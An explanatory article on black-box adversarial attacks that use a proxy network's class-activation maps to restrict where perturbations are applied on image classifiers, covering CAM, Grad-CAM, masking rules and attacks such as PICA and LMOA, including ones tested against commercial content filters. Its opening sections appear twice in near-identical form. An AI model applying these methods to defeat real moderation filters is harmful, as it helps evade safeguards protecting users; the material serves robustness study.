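# Using a proxy network's class-activation maps to guide attacks on an unseen image classifier

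## Class-activation maps and black-box attacks

An adversarial attack on an image classifier slightly alters a picture so that a neural network that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered copy. Many attacks may change any pixel, but others change only part of the picture. One way to choose that part is with a class-activation map (CAM), a heat map showing which image regions raised a network's score for one class. Computing a CAM requires access to the network's internals, which an attacker facing a commercial image service does not have. The attacker therefore computes the map on a different, openly available network and uses it to guide the attack on the service's network. The network under attack is the target, and the open network that stands in for it is the proxy, which papers also call a surrogate, substitute or reference model.

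Knowing which parts of an image a classifier relies on can save an attacker effort. Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Local Black-box Adversarial Attacks* with one photograph of a Siberian husky. ResNet50, a widely used classifier, recognised the dog with 51.82% confidence. When they removed the background, its confidence rose to 66.04%. When they left only the background, its confidence in "husky" fell to 0.26% and its top answer became a cockatoo. If the label depends mainly on the dog, effort spent on changing the background is mostly wasted. However, one photograph is weak evidence, and some of the evidence below suggests the opposite.

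### Adversarial examples and the attacker's access

Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ an image, $c(x)$ its true label and $\delta$ the perturbation, or change, that the attacker adds to the image. The altered image $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, describes the two possible goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, so that $f(x+\delta) \neq c(x)$. A targeted attack succeeds only if $f(x+\delta) = \hat{y}$, where $\hat{y}$ is a specific wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. The success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack reaches its goal.

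The change has to stay small, or people would notice it. Most attacks therefore work under a perturbation budget $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$, where the choice of $p$ fixes what "small" means:

- $L_0$ counts the pixels that the attacker changed, however much each one changed.
- $L_2$ is the straight-line length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value.

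None of these matches human eyesight very well, which is why Xiang and colleagues also report measures of visible distortion.

The attacker uses the map as a binary mask that sets which pixels may change. Under an $L_\infty$ budget, a mask only removes options, because every perturbation it allows was already allowed without it. An attacker with full access to the target and a perfect optimiser could therefore never raise the success rate by adding one. A mask can help only by reducing the number of queries to the target, making the noise less visible, or guiding a search that imperfect information would otherwise misdirect.

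In the white-box case, the attacker knows the target's weights and can compute the gradient, which shows how much raising each pixel value would help or hurt the attack. In the black-box case, the weights are hidden and the attacker has at most the target's answers. Suya and colleagues grade these answers by detail, from a score for every class, to scores for the top few classes, to a label alone. In the most restrictive setting, the attacker cannot query the target at all before sending the final image. Real services fall between full access and none. *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial filters for pornographic images. Baidu's filter returned a probability, while Google's returned only a verbal grade such as "likely" or "very unlikely".

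A query is one image sent to the target and the label or score it returns. A query attack uses these results to improve its perturbation. If the target returns scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by finite differences, which takes two queries per pixel value, one with the value raised slightly and one with it lowered. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a single gradient estimate would take about 301,000 queries, unless the attacker reduces the number by grouping pixels. A mask that limits the attack to a quarter of the image would reduce it to about 75,000. Attacks that see only labels can need even more queries. Li and colleagues cite a figure of about 1.2 million for an early method, the Boundary Attack, to find an adversarial image for ResNet-50. Amazon and Microsoft then charged $1 per thousand queries, so the attack would have cost about $1,200.

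### What carries over from one network to another

An attacker who cannot query the target can still try a transfer attack, because adversarial examples often carry over between networks. The attacker computes the whole perturbation on one or more proxies, with full access to them, and then tries it on the target. According to Suya and colleagues, success depends on how closely the proxy resembles the target near the relevant decision boundaries (the borders in image space where the predicted label flips) and on whether the attack found a weakness that is not specific to the proxy. Much of the research they survey is aimed at keeping the perturbation from overfitting to the proxy, for instance by attacking several proxies at once or varying the image during the computation.

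Attacks can also combine proxies with queries, which Suya and colleagues call hybrid attacks. The proxy may supply a better starting image for the query attack, or it may narrow the search space, as a mask from the proxy's class-activation map does.

Xiang and colleagues treat whether a map carries over and whether a perturbation carries over as separate properties. A perturbation carries over if the same pixel changes push both networks across a decision boundary, while a map carries over if both networks rely on the same regions. Either could happen without the other. Two networks might both recognise a husky by its head but respond to different textures there, so the proxy's map would be right for the target but its perturbation would be useless. Or a perturbation spread over the whole picture might fool both networks even though one relies on the head and the other on the legs.

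In Xiang and colleagues' method, the perturbation only needs to bring the image closer to the target's decision boundary, even if it doesn't fool the target. The method depends more on the map, which determines the pixels the attack can change from then on. If the target relies on a region that the proxy's map leaves out, more queries will not bring it back into the search. How much the maps of different networks overlap has to be measured.

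### From feature maps to CAM

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced CAM for convolutional networks, then the dominant type of image classifier. These networks pass an image through a series of layers that each scan for local patterns. The last convolutional layer outputs feature maps, small grids in which each number records how strongly one learned pattern is present at that location. Here $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of feature map $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ is the number of cells in the grid.

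CAM needs a network that does only two more things after this layer. First it averages each feature map over all its cells, an operation called global average pooling:

$$F^k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

Then it computes the score of each class $c$ as a weighted sum of these averages, with weights $w^c_k$ learned in training:

$$S^c = \sum_k w^c_k F^k$$

A large positive $w^c_k$ means that pattern $k$ speaks for class $c$. Zhou and colleagues put the first formula into the second and exchange the order of the sums:

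$$S^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} M^c_{ij}$$

The bracket $M^c_{ij}$ is the class-activation map. Its average over all cells equals the class score, so the map divides the whole score among places in the image. This assumes that the usual constant term is zero, as Zhou and colleagues set it. They write the pooling as a sum instead of an average, which changes only a constant factor. Stretching the small grid to the size of the image gives the heat map. The stretching is approximate because a cell in the last layer responds to a wider area of the image than the patch it covers.

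Each CAM is specific to one class. For a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part, while the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part. A CAM can also highlight just part of an object rather than outline it. For a briard, a breed of sheepdog, it marked the head, so an attacker who used that map as a mask would leave the dog's body unchanged.

This derivation works only for certain architectures. Many networks of the period ended in several fully connected layers, which mix all positions together. Zhou and colleagues had to remove these layers and train the networks further on the 1.3 million training images of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. The share of images whose top label was wrong rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGGnet and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet.

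### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) removed the need to rebuild the network. It uses gradients to estimate how much a feature map matters to a class when no single weight links the two.

The procedure starts with a normal forward pass. The image goes through the network, and the attacker (or anyone else) keeps the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer and the raw score $y^c$ of the class in question, before the final step that turns scores into probabilities. A backward pass then gives the gradient $\partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$ for every cell, which tells how fast the class score would rise if that cell's value rose. Averaging these gradients over the grid yields one weight per feature map:

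$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with every negative value set to zero. The function that does this is the ReLU:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

Bilinear interpolation, which fills in the values between grid cells smoothly, then enlarges $L^c$ to the size of the image.

A tiny case shows the arithmetic. Suppose the last layer has two feature maps of two by two cells:

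$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 0\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 2\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose also that the gradients for the first map are 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, which average 0.5, and that those for the second are −0.1, −0.4, −0.2 and −0.3, which average −0.25. The weighted sum is

$$0.5\,A^1 - 0.25\,A^2 = \begin{pmatrix}2 & -0.5\\ 0.5 & -0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

and after the ReLU

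$$L^c = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\ 0.5 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

In a 224-by-224-pixel image, each of these four cells would cover 112 by 112 pixels. The heat map would be hottest at the upper left, faintly warm at the lower left and cold along the right edge. Real grids are finer, but still coarse. VGG-16's grid is 14 by 14, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues suspect this coarseness is why their maps missed the thin frames of bicycles.

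For a network of the kind Zhou and colleagues built, Grad-CAM produces the same map as CAM, except that it also applies a ReLU. The gradient is $w^c_k/Z$ in every cell, so its average is also $w^c_k/Z$, and the constant $1/Z$ drops out when the map is rescaled. Selvaraju and colleagues justify the ReLU by arguing that negative cells probably belong to other objects in the picture. They tested it by drawing a box around the hottest region and comparing the box with the object's true position. The error rate was 59.65% with the ReLU and 74.98% without it.

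Some of the negative cells that the ReLU removes might be useful to an attacker. In the worked example, the right-hand column lowers the class score, so strengthening the pattern there would push the network away from the correct label, which is the goal of an untargeted attack. The ReLU sets that column to zero, so the map shows it as having no influence.

Finding objects is also a different task from finding the places where a change will alter the network's output. Selvaraju and colleagues came closer to the second when they covered patches of 2,510 images one at a time, recorded how far the class score changed, and compared the result with their maps. Grad-CAM reached a rank correlation of 0.254 with these measurements, against 0.208 for CAM. On this scale 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. So Grad-CAM did better than its predecessor, but a map can be a rough guide even for the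 network that produced it, before anyone carries it over to another. (Covering a patch is much cruder than an adversarial perturbation, and I would not expect the figure to translate directly.)

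## Class-activation maps and black-box attacks

An adversarial attack on an image classifier alters a picture slightly so that a neural network that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered copy. Many attacks may change any pixel, while others change only a selected part of the picture. One way to select that part is with a class-activation map (CAM), a heat map showing which image regions raised a network's score for one class. Computing a CAM requires access to the network's internals, which an attacker facing a commercial image service doesn't have. The attacker therefore computes the map on a different, openly available network and uses it to guide the attack. The network under attack is called the target, and the open network that stands in for it is called the proxy. Papers also call the proxy a surrogate, substitute or reference model.

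Knowing where to alter an image can spare an attacker unnecessary changes. *Local Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Xiang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with one photograph of a Siberian husky. ResNet50, a widely used classifier, recognised the dog with 51.82% confidence. When the background was removed, its confidence rose to 66.04%. When only the background was left, its confidence in "husky" fell to 0.26% and its top prediction became "cockatoo". If the label depends on the dog, an attacker gains little by changing the background. One photograph is weak evidence, though, and some of the evidence below points the other way.

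### Adversarial examples and the attacker's access

An attacker adds a small change $\delta$, called a perturbation, to an image $x$ whose true label is $c(x)$. If $x+\delta$ fools the classifier $f$, it is an adversarial example. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) distinguish two goals in *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, so that $f(x+\delta) \neq c(x)$. A targeted attack succeeds only if $f(x+\delta) = \hat{y}$, where $\hat{y}$ is a wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. The success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack succeeds.

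The change has to stay small, or people would notice it. Most attacks therefore work under a perturbation budget $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$, where the choice of $p$ fixes what "small" means:

- $L_0$ counts the pixels that the attacker changed, however much each one changed.
- $L_2$ is the straight-line length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value.

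None of these matches human eyesight very well, which is why Xiang and colleagues also report measures of visible distortion.

A class-activation map can serve as a binary mask that selects which pixels may change. Under an $L_\infty$ budget, a mask only removes options, because every perturbation it allows was already available without it. An attacker with full access to the target and a perfect optimiser therefore could not raise the success rate by adding a mask. Any benefit must come from fewer queries to the target, less visible noise, or a better search when the attacker has limited information.

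In the "white-box" case, the attacker has full access to the target's weights and can compute the gradient, which shows whether raising each pixel value would help the attack and by how much. In the black-box case, the attacker cannot see the weights and has at most the target's answers. Suya and colleagues grade these answers by detail, since the target may return a score for every class, scores for the top few classes, or only a label. In the harshest setting, the attacker cannot query the target at all before sending the final image. Commercial services differ in how much detail they return. Among the filters for pornographic images examined in *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2019), Baidu's returned a probability, while Google's returned only a verbal grade such as "likely" or "very unlikely".

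A query is one image that the attacker sends to the target, together with the label or score that comes back. A query attack uses these answers to improve its perturbation. With scores available, the attacker can estimate the gradient by finite differences, raising one pixel value a little, lowering it a little, and comparing the two scores. That takes two queries per value. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, so one gradient estimate would take about 301,000 queries, unless the attacker treats pixels in groups. A mask covering a quarter of the image would reduce that to about 75,000. Attacks that see only labels can also need a very large number of queries. Li and colleagues cite about 1.2 million predictions for one early method, the Boundary Attack, to find an adversarial image for ResNet-50. At the dollar per thousand queries that Amazon and Microsoft then charged,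 that would cost about $1,200.

### What carries over from one network to another

An attacker who can't query the target can still attack it, because adversarial examples made for one network often fool others. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the whole perturbation on one or more proxies, with full access to them, and then tries the result on the target. According to Suya and colleagues, success depends on how closely the proxy resembles the target near the relevant decision boundaries (the borders in image space where the predicted label changes) and on whether the attack exploits a weakness that isn't specific to the proxy. Much of the research they survey aims to keep the perturbation from overfitting to the proxy, for instance by attacking several proxies at once or by varying the image while computing the perturbation.

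An attack can also combine a proxy with queries, which the survey calls a hybrid attack. The proxy may supply a better starting image for the query attack, or it may narrow the space that the query attack searches. A mask made from the proxy's class-activation map narrows the search space.

Xiang and colleagues treat whether a map carries over from the proxy to the target as a separate property from whether a perturbation does. A perturbation carries over if the same pixel changes change both networks' predictions, and a map carries over if both networks rely on the same regions of the image. Either could happen without the other. Two networks might both recognise a husky by its head but respond to different textures there, so the proxy's map would be right for the target but its perturbation would be useless. Or a perturbation covering the whole picture might fool both networks even though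 one relies on the head and the other on the legs.

In their attack, the perturbation only has to move the image closer to the target's boundary, not fool the target outright. The map matters more, because it determines which pixels the attack can change from then on. If the target relies on a region that the proxy's map leaves out, the attack can't search that region, however many queries it makes. How much the maps of different networks overlap has to be measured.

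### From feature maps to CAM

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced CAM for convolutional networks, the dominant type of image classifier at the time. Such a network passes an image through a series of layers that detect local patterns. The last convolutional layer outputs a stack of feature maps, one for each learned pattern. Each map is a small grid of numbers that measure how strongly its pattern is present at each location. Here $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of feature map $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ is the number of cells in the grid.

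CAM needs a network that does only two more things after this layer to reach a class score. First it averages each feature map over all its cells (global average pooling):

$$F^k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

Then it computes the score of each class $c$ as a weighted sum of these averages, with weights $w^c_k$ that the network learned in training:

$$S^c = \sum_k w^c_k F^k$$

A large positive $w^c_k$ means that pattern $k$ speaks for class $c$. Putting the first formula into the second and exchanging the order of the sums gives

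$$S^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} M^c_{ij}$$

The bracket, $M^c_{ij}$, is the class-activation map. Its average over all cells is exactly the class score, so the map divides the whole score among places in the image. Zhou and colleagues set the constant term to zero and write the pooling as a sum, which changes only a constant factor. Stretching the small grid to the size of the image gives the heat map. The stretching is approximate because a cell in the last layer responds to a wider area of the image than the patch it covers in the heat map.

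Each CAM is specific to one class. For a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part, and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part. A CAM may also highlight only part of an object. For a briard, a breed of sheepdog, it highlighted the head, so an attacker who used that map as a mask would leave most of the dog's body unchanged.

This derivation works only for certain architectures. Several leading networks of the period ended in fully connected layers, which mix all positions together, so Zhou and colleagues had to remove these layers and train the networks further on the 1.3 million training images of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. This raised the share of images whose top label was wrong from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGGnet and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet.

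### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) removed the need to rebuild the network. When no single weight links a feature map to a class, it uses gradients to estimate how much the feature map matters to that class.

The procedure starts with a normal forward pass. The image goes through the network, and whoever wants the map keeps the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer and the raw score $y^c$ of the class in question, before the final step that turns scores into probabilities. A backward pass then gives the gradient $\partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$ for every cell, which tells how fast the class score would rise if that cell's value rose. Averaging these gradients over the grid yields one weight per feature map:

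$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, passed through a function called the ReLU, which sets every negative value to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

Bilinear interpolation, which fills in the values between grid cells smoothly, then enlarges $L^c$ to the size of the image.

A tiny case shows the arithmetic. Suppose the last layer has two feature maps of two by two cells:

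$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 0\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 2\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose also that the gradients for the first map are 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, which average 0.5, and that those for the second are −0.1, −0.4, −0.2 and −0.3, which average −0.25. The weighted sum is

$$0.5\,A^1 - 0.25\,A^2 = \begin{pmatrix}2 & -0.5\\ 0.5 & -0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

and after the ReLU

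$$L^c = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\ 0.5 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, each of these four cells would cover 112 by 112 pixels. The heat map would be hottest at the upper left, faintly warm at the lower left and cold along the right edge. Real grids are finer but still coarse. VGG-16's is 14 by 14, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues suspect that this coarseness is why their maps missed some very thin bicycles.

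For the kind of network CAM requires, Grad-CAM gives the same weights as CAM, up to a constant factor. The gradient is $w^c_k/Z$ in every cell, so its average is also $w^c_k/Z$, and rescaling the map for display removes the constant $1/Z$. The remaining difference is Grad-CAM's ReLU. Selvaraju and colleagues justify it by arguing that negative cells probably belong to other objects in the picture. When they used the maps to draw boxes around objects in ImageNet photographs, the error rate was 59.65% with the ReLU and 74.98% without it.

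The ReLU sets negative cells to zero, but an attacker might want to keep some of them. In the worked example, the right-hand column lowers the class score, yet after the ReLU it appears to have no influence. Strengthening the pattern there would push the network away from the correct label, which is the goal of an untargeted attack.

Finding objects is also a different task from finding the places where a change will alter the network's output. Selvaraju and colleagues came closer to testing the second when they covered patches of 2,510 images, recorded how much the class score changed, and compared the results with their maps. Grad-CAM reached a rank correlation of 0.254 with these measurements, against 0.208 for CAM, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Grad-CAM's correlation is still modest, even though the maps were tested on the network that produced them rather than on a different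 one. Covering a patch is much cruder than an adversarial perturbation, so the figure may not apply directly to attacks.

### Why the attacker needs a proxy

An attacker can't run Grad-CAM on the target because it needs the feature maps and the gradients of the score with respect to them, and a service that returns only labels or scores provides neither. An attacker who sees scores could cover patches of the image one at a time and watch the score drop, but each patch requires a query, and the map is meant to reduce the number of queries. With a proxy, the attacker can compute a map on their own machine using one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

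Xiang and colleagues require only that the proxy perform the same classification task as the target, and it may be less accurate. In their main experiments, the proxy was VGG16 and the targets were ResNet50 and Inception-V3. The attacker saw only the target's top label and its probability. They compute the proxy's Grad-CAM map for the true label and threshold it to produce a mask.

### Earlier attacks confined to the subject

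Attacks on only the important part of an image predate this use of a proxy. In *Robust Superpixel-Guided Attentional Adversarial Attack*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2020) confined the perturbation to salient regions after finding that changes to the background had less effect. They also applied the same perturbation to every pixel within a superpixel, a small patch of neighbouring pixels with similar colour. The resulting images held up better against defences that process the image before classification and against detectors that look for statistical traces of tampering.

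이's slides, a student's summary of *Robust Superpixel-Guided Attentional Adversarial Attack* under the same title, provide some second-hand detail. The attack used a CAM to identify salient regions and converted it into a binary mask. With a single gradient step, the confined attack did worse than an unconfined one. With many steps, it fooled networks nearly 100% of the time under full access, about as often as the unconfined attack, and did better in most black-box tests. The attack used the mask and superpixels together, so these results don't isolate the CAM's contribution.

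Li and colleagues had already restricted black-box attacks to an image's main subject in 2019, without using a CAM. They found the subject (usually a person) with a segmentation model, a network that assigns every pixel to an object class, and changed only the subject's pixels. One of their attacks picks 50 of these pixels at random, changes each in a separate copy of the image, and queries the target with all 50 copies. It keeps the ten changes that lowered the score most and repeats. Against commercial filters for violent, political and pornographic images, this attack succeeded in 19% to 100% of cases, depending on the service and the type of image. Xiang and colleagues object that training a segmentation model takes a lot of work, because people must label its training images pixel by pixel, whereas a proxy classifier needs one label per image.

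The same experiments also give some reason to doubt the premise. Li and colleagues took 100 animal pictures and painted the whole background white, leaving the animal untouched. VGG16 misclassified 80% of the results, ResNet50 58% and Inception-V3 38%. In another test, on Baidu's online classifier, they were surprised to find that doubling the brightness of randomly scattered pixels did more damage than doing the same to pixels on the animal. They still concluded that the subject is the better place to attack, partly because Inception-V3 classified about 60% of the pictures correctly without the background. Whitening the background is a very large change, so the results are weak evidence about where a small perturbation works best. But by this measure VGG16 relied on the background about twice as much as Inception-V3, and those are two of the networks that Xiang and colleagues later paired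 as proxy and target.

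## Restricting a query attack to the region a proxy marks

A query attack can use the proxy's map to limit its search. The attacker computes the map on the proxy, enlarges it to the size of the image, and applies a threshold to turn it into a mask. The attacker then queries the target as in any other query attack, but changes only pixels inside the mask.

Three attacks from 2021 use this approach. *PICA* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2021) combines the mask with an evolutionary algorithm, a search method that needs no gradient. *Attention-Guided Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Large-Scale Multiobjective Evolutionary Optimization* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2021) introduces LMOA, which uses a heavier evolutionary algorithm. Xiang and colleagues first used the proxy to perturb the image inside the mask, then attacked the target starting from that image.

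The mask is meant to reduce the number of queries an attack needs. In *Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2018) observed that for most black-box attacks this number grew in proportion to the size of the image, so a single 299-by-299-pixel photograph could take hundreds of thousands of queries. In Xiang and colleagues' experiments, the mask alone reduced the number of queries by 10% to 72%, depending largely on the search method.

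### From heat map to mask

The threshold decides how much of the picture the attack may touch. Let $L_{ij}$ be the value of the enlarged map at the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, and let $B_{ij}$ be 1 where the attacker may change the pixel and 0 elsewhere. PICA and LMOA keep every pixel at which the map is not zero:

$$B_{ij} = 1 \iff L_{ij} \neq 0$$

Xiang and colleagues keep only the pixels at or above the map's own average, $\bar L$:

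$$B_{ij} = 1 \iff L_{ij} \ge \bar L$$

The small Grad-CAM map from the worked example shows the difference:

$$L^c = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\ 0.5 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

Only the left-hand column is non-zero, so the non-zero rule keeps half the image. The average of the four cells is $(2+0+0.5+0)/4 = 0.625$. Only the upper-left cell reaches that value, so the mean rule keeps a quarter. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. The non-zero rule leaves 75,264 of them to search, and the mean rule leaves 37,632.

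These counts treat each cell as a solid block, but bilinear interpolation blurs the borders between cells, which has a large effect on a grid this coarse. Heat from the left-hand column spreads halfway across the right-hand one, so the non-zero rule would keep about 75% of the picture and the mean rule about 37%. The non-zero rule is affected more because it keeps any pixel with a trace of heat. On VGG-16's 14 by 14 grid, heat spreads only about eight pixels past the edge of a hot cell.

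The mean rule yields a small mask when the map has one sharp peak and a large one when the map's values are high almost everywhere. If the values are 2, 2, 2 and 0, for example, the average is 1.5 and the mask covers three quarters of the image. The mask is never empty, because at least one value always reaches the average.

The non-zero rule only makes sense if the map contains exact zeros. A Grad-CAM map usually does because of its ReLU. The original CAM has no ReLU and its cells are rarely exactly zero, so the rule would keep nearly the whole picture, including regions that lower the class's score. PICA and LMOA both use the original CAM. Their illustrations show regions outside the mask, so some step must have produced zeros there, but neither paper describes it, and anyone repeating the attacks would have to guess what it was.

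None of the three papers varies its threshold or reports the average size of its masks. This omission matters because a mask can also be too small. Zhou, Wang and Zhu (2022) ran into this problem in *Object-Attentional Untargeted Adversarial Attack* with SimBA, an attack that picks one pixel value at random and shifts it by a fixed step. SimBA keeps the change if the score of the true class falls, and otherwise tries the opposite shift. They confined SimBA to the main object, which they located with ready-made detectors instead of a proxy classifier's map. When they used only HVPNet, a network that marks whatever would catch a human eye, the median number of queries against ResNet50 fell from 1,018 to 950, but the average rose from 1,538 to 1,675.

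A lower median with a higher average suggests that the typical image became easier to attack while some became much harder. HVPNet sometimes covered only part of an object, and in one picture labelled "keyboard" it marked the screen instead. Zhou, Wang and Zhu therefore added a second detector that draws a box around each object. They normally attacked the overlap of the two regions, but used the whole box if it was more than three times as large as the overlap. The average fell to 1,465 queries, about 5% below unrestricted SimBA. A proxy's map can also cover only part of an object, as the map of the briard's head did.

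### Evolutionary search inside the mask: PICA and LMOA

PICA and LMOA each use an evolutionary algorithm that keeps a population of 50 candidate perturbations. In each round, the algorithm mixes the values of existing candidates to make new ones, alters a few values at random, and queries the target once for each new candidate. It then keeps the best 50 from the old and new candidates combined. Both attacks use SqueezeNet, a small open classifier, as the proxy, and they use it only to produce the mask.

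"Best" has two meanings here, because the attacker wants to fool the target and also to change the picture as little as possible. Let $p_c(x+\delta)$ be the probability that the target gives the true class for the altered image. The algorithm minimises two quantities at once:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \big(\,p_c(x+\delta),\ \|\delta\|_2\,\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le x_i + \delta_i \le 255$$

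with $\delta_i = 0$ everywhere outside the mask. The constraint only keeps pixel values within the legal range. Earlier evolutionary attacks had added the two quantities into a single score, and the result depended heavily on the weight that the attacker gave to each.

With two goals, usually no single candidate is best. Suppose candidate A lowers the true class's probability to 30% with a perturbation of size 3, candidate B to 40% with size 4, and candidate C to 10% with size 6. A is better than B on both goals, so the algorithm can drop B. Neither A nor C is better than the other on both, so both stay. After the last round, the attacker picks the candidate with the smallest perturbation among the remaining ones that fool the target.

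The number of values matters because the search can make only a limited number of queries. LMOA runs for 200 rounds with 50 candidates each, or 10,000 queries per image. Searching all 150,528 values leaves about one query for every 15 values. A mask that keeps half the image leaves one for every seven or eight, and a mask that keeps a quarter leaves about one for every four.

PICA further reduces the number of values the attack can change. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so Wang and colleagues reasoned that changing both pixels in a neighbouring pair would be redundant. They lay a checkerboard over the mask and let the attack change only the squares of one colour, which would reduce the 75,264 values of the non-zero mask in the worked example to 37,632. They argue that this makes the problem small enough for a general-purpose evolutionary algorithm, and they use a standard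 one, NSGA-II, also with a limit of 10,000 queries.

LMOA keeps all the pixels in the mask and changes the algorithm instead. It represents each value of the perturbation as a product, $\delta_i = b_i r_i$, where $b_i$ is 1 if the value is to be changed and 0 if not, and $r_i$ is the amount of the change. During the attack, the algorithm trains two small neural networks on the best candidates so far to compress the long lists of $b_i$ and $r_i$ into much shorter ones. It can then mix and alter candidates in compressed form. Wang and colleagues also multiply the random starting perturbations by 0.2 so that the search begins close to the original picture.

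Both attacks nearly always fooled their targets. Wang and colleagues tested PICA on 100 ImageNet photographs, and it lowered accuracy from 85% to 0% for ResNet-101 and from 83% to 2% for Inception-v3. An older evolutionary attack, which perturbs the whole image in blocks, left ResNet-101 at 7% and Inception-v3 at 18%. Wang and colleagues tested LMOA on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and it lowered accuracy to 0% for both classifiers, from 77.1% for ResNet-101 and 78.4% for Inception-v3. In their comparison, the Boundary Attack left 30% accuracy after 125,000 queries, and ZOO, which estimates gradients by finite differences, left 10% to 12% after more than 220,000.

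An accuracy of 0% is less decisive than it sounds because neither attack limits the size of its perturbations, so any legal change that fools the target counts as a success. The average $L_2$ size is therefore needed to judge whether the changes were small. LMOA's perturbations averaged about 4 on both targets, smaller than ZOO's 4.82 and 7.51 but far larger than the Boundary Attack's 0.036 and 0.19. The Boundary Attack also uses only the target's labels, while LMOA uses a probability from every query, so their query counts are for different tasks. The accuracy figures also include images that the target had already misclassified, where LMOA only raised its confidence in the wrong label. For example, Inception-v3 classified a vulture as a kite, and LMOA raised its confidence in "kite" from 15% to 71%.

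These results are weak evidence of how much the map itself helps. Wang and colleagues also compared LMOA with the older block-based attack on 30 images. The older attack failed to fool ResNet-101 on two images and Inception-v3 on five, while LMOA fooled both models on all 30. But the two attacks differ in search algorithm as well as mask. The algorithm matters, since in a test on two images, NSGA-II and another standard algorithm also fooled both models when restricted to the mask, but with larger perturbations.

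To isolate the map's effect, an experimenter would run the same algorithm with and without the map on many images. LMOA and PICA each make this comparison on only one image. LMOA's masked search shows less noise than the unmasked search after five rounds and after 200. PICA's masked version changes fewer pixels and still fools the target. These results are partly guaranteed, because a perturbation confined to a region leaves the rest of the image unchanged. A single image also can't show whether the mask saved queries or raised the success rate. PICA's test of the checkerboard uses a single photograph as well.

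Wang and colleagues also report in a footnote that they tried several proxies and that LMOA's performance was not sensitive to the type. They don't name the other proxies or give a table of results. Any proxy's mask would still leave the attack tens of thousands of values to change, with no limit on the size of the changes, so the claim could be true even if the proxies' maps disagreed.

### A starting image made on the proxy

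Xiang and colleagues get more use out of the proxy. Once they have the mask, they attack the proxy itself, VGG16, with full access to its gradients, but only inside the mask. Their method adapts BIM, a simple white-box attack that repeatedly moves every pixel value by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the network's error. With $J$ for the proxy's error on the true label $y$, one step is

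$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(x_t + \epsilon_1\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y)) \odot B\big)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient, the symbol $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel so that values outside the mask stay unchanged, and "clip" brings any out-of-range pixel value back into the legal range. The attack takes at most five steps of 1.5 grey levels on a scale of 255. It sends the picture to the target after each step and stops as soon as the picture fools the target, so it uses at most five queries.

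If it doesn't, the half-finished picture becomes the starting point for the query attack. Xiang and colleagues tested two ways of finishing the job.

Gradient estimation uses finite differences, but only inside the mask:

$$\hat\nabla_{mn} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{f_y(x+\epsilon e_{mn}) - f_y(x-\epsilon e_{mn})}{2\epsilon} & \text{if } B_{mn}=1\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

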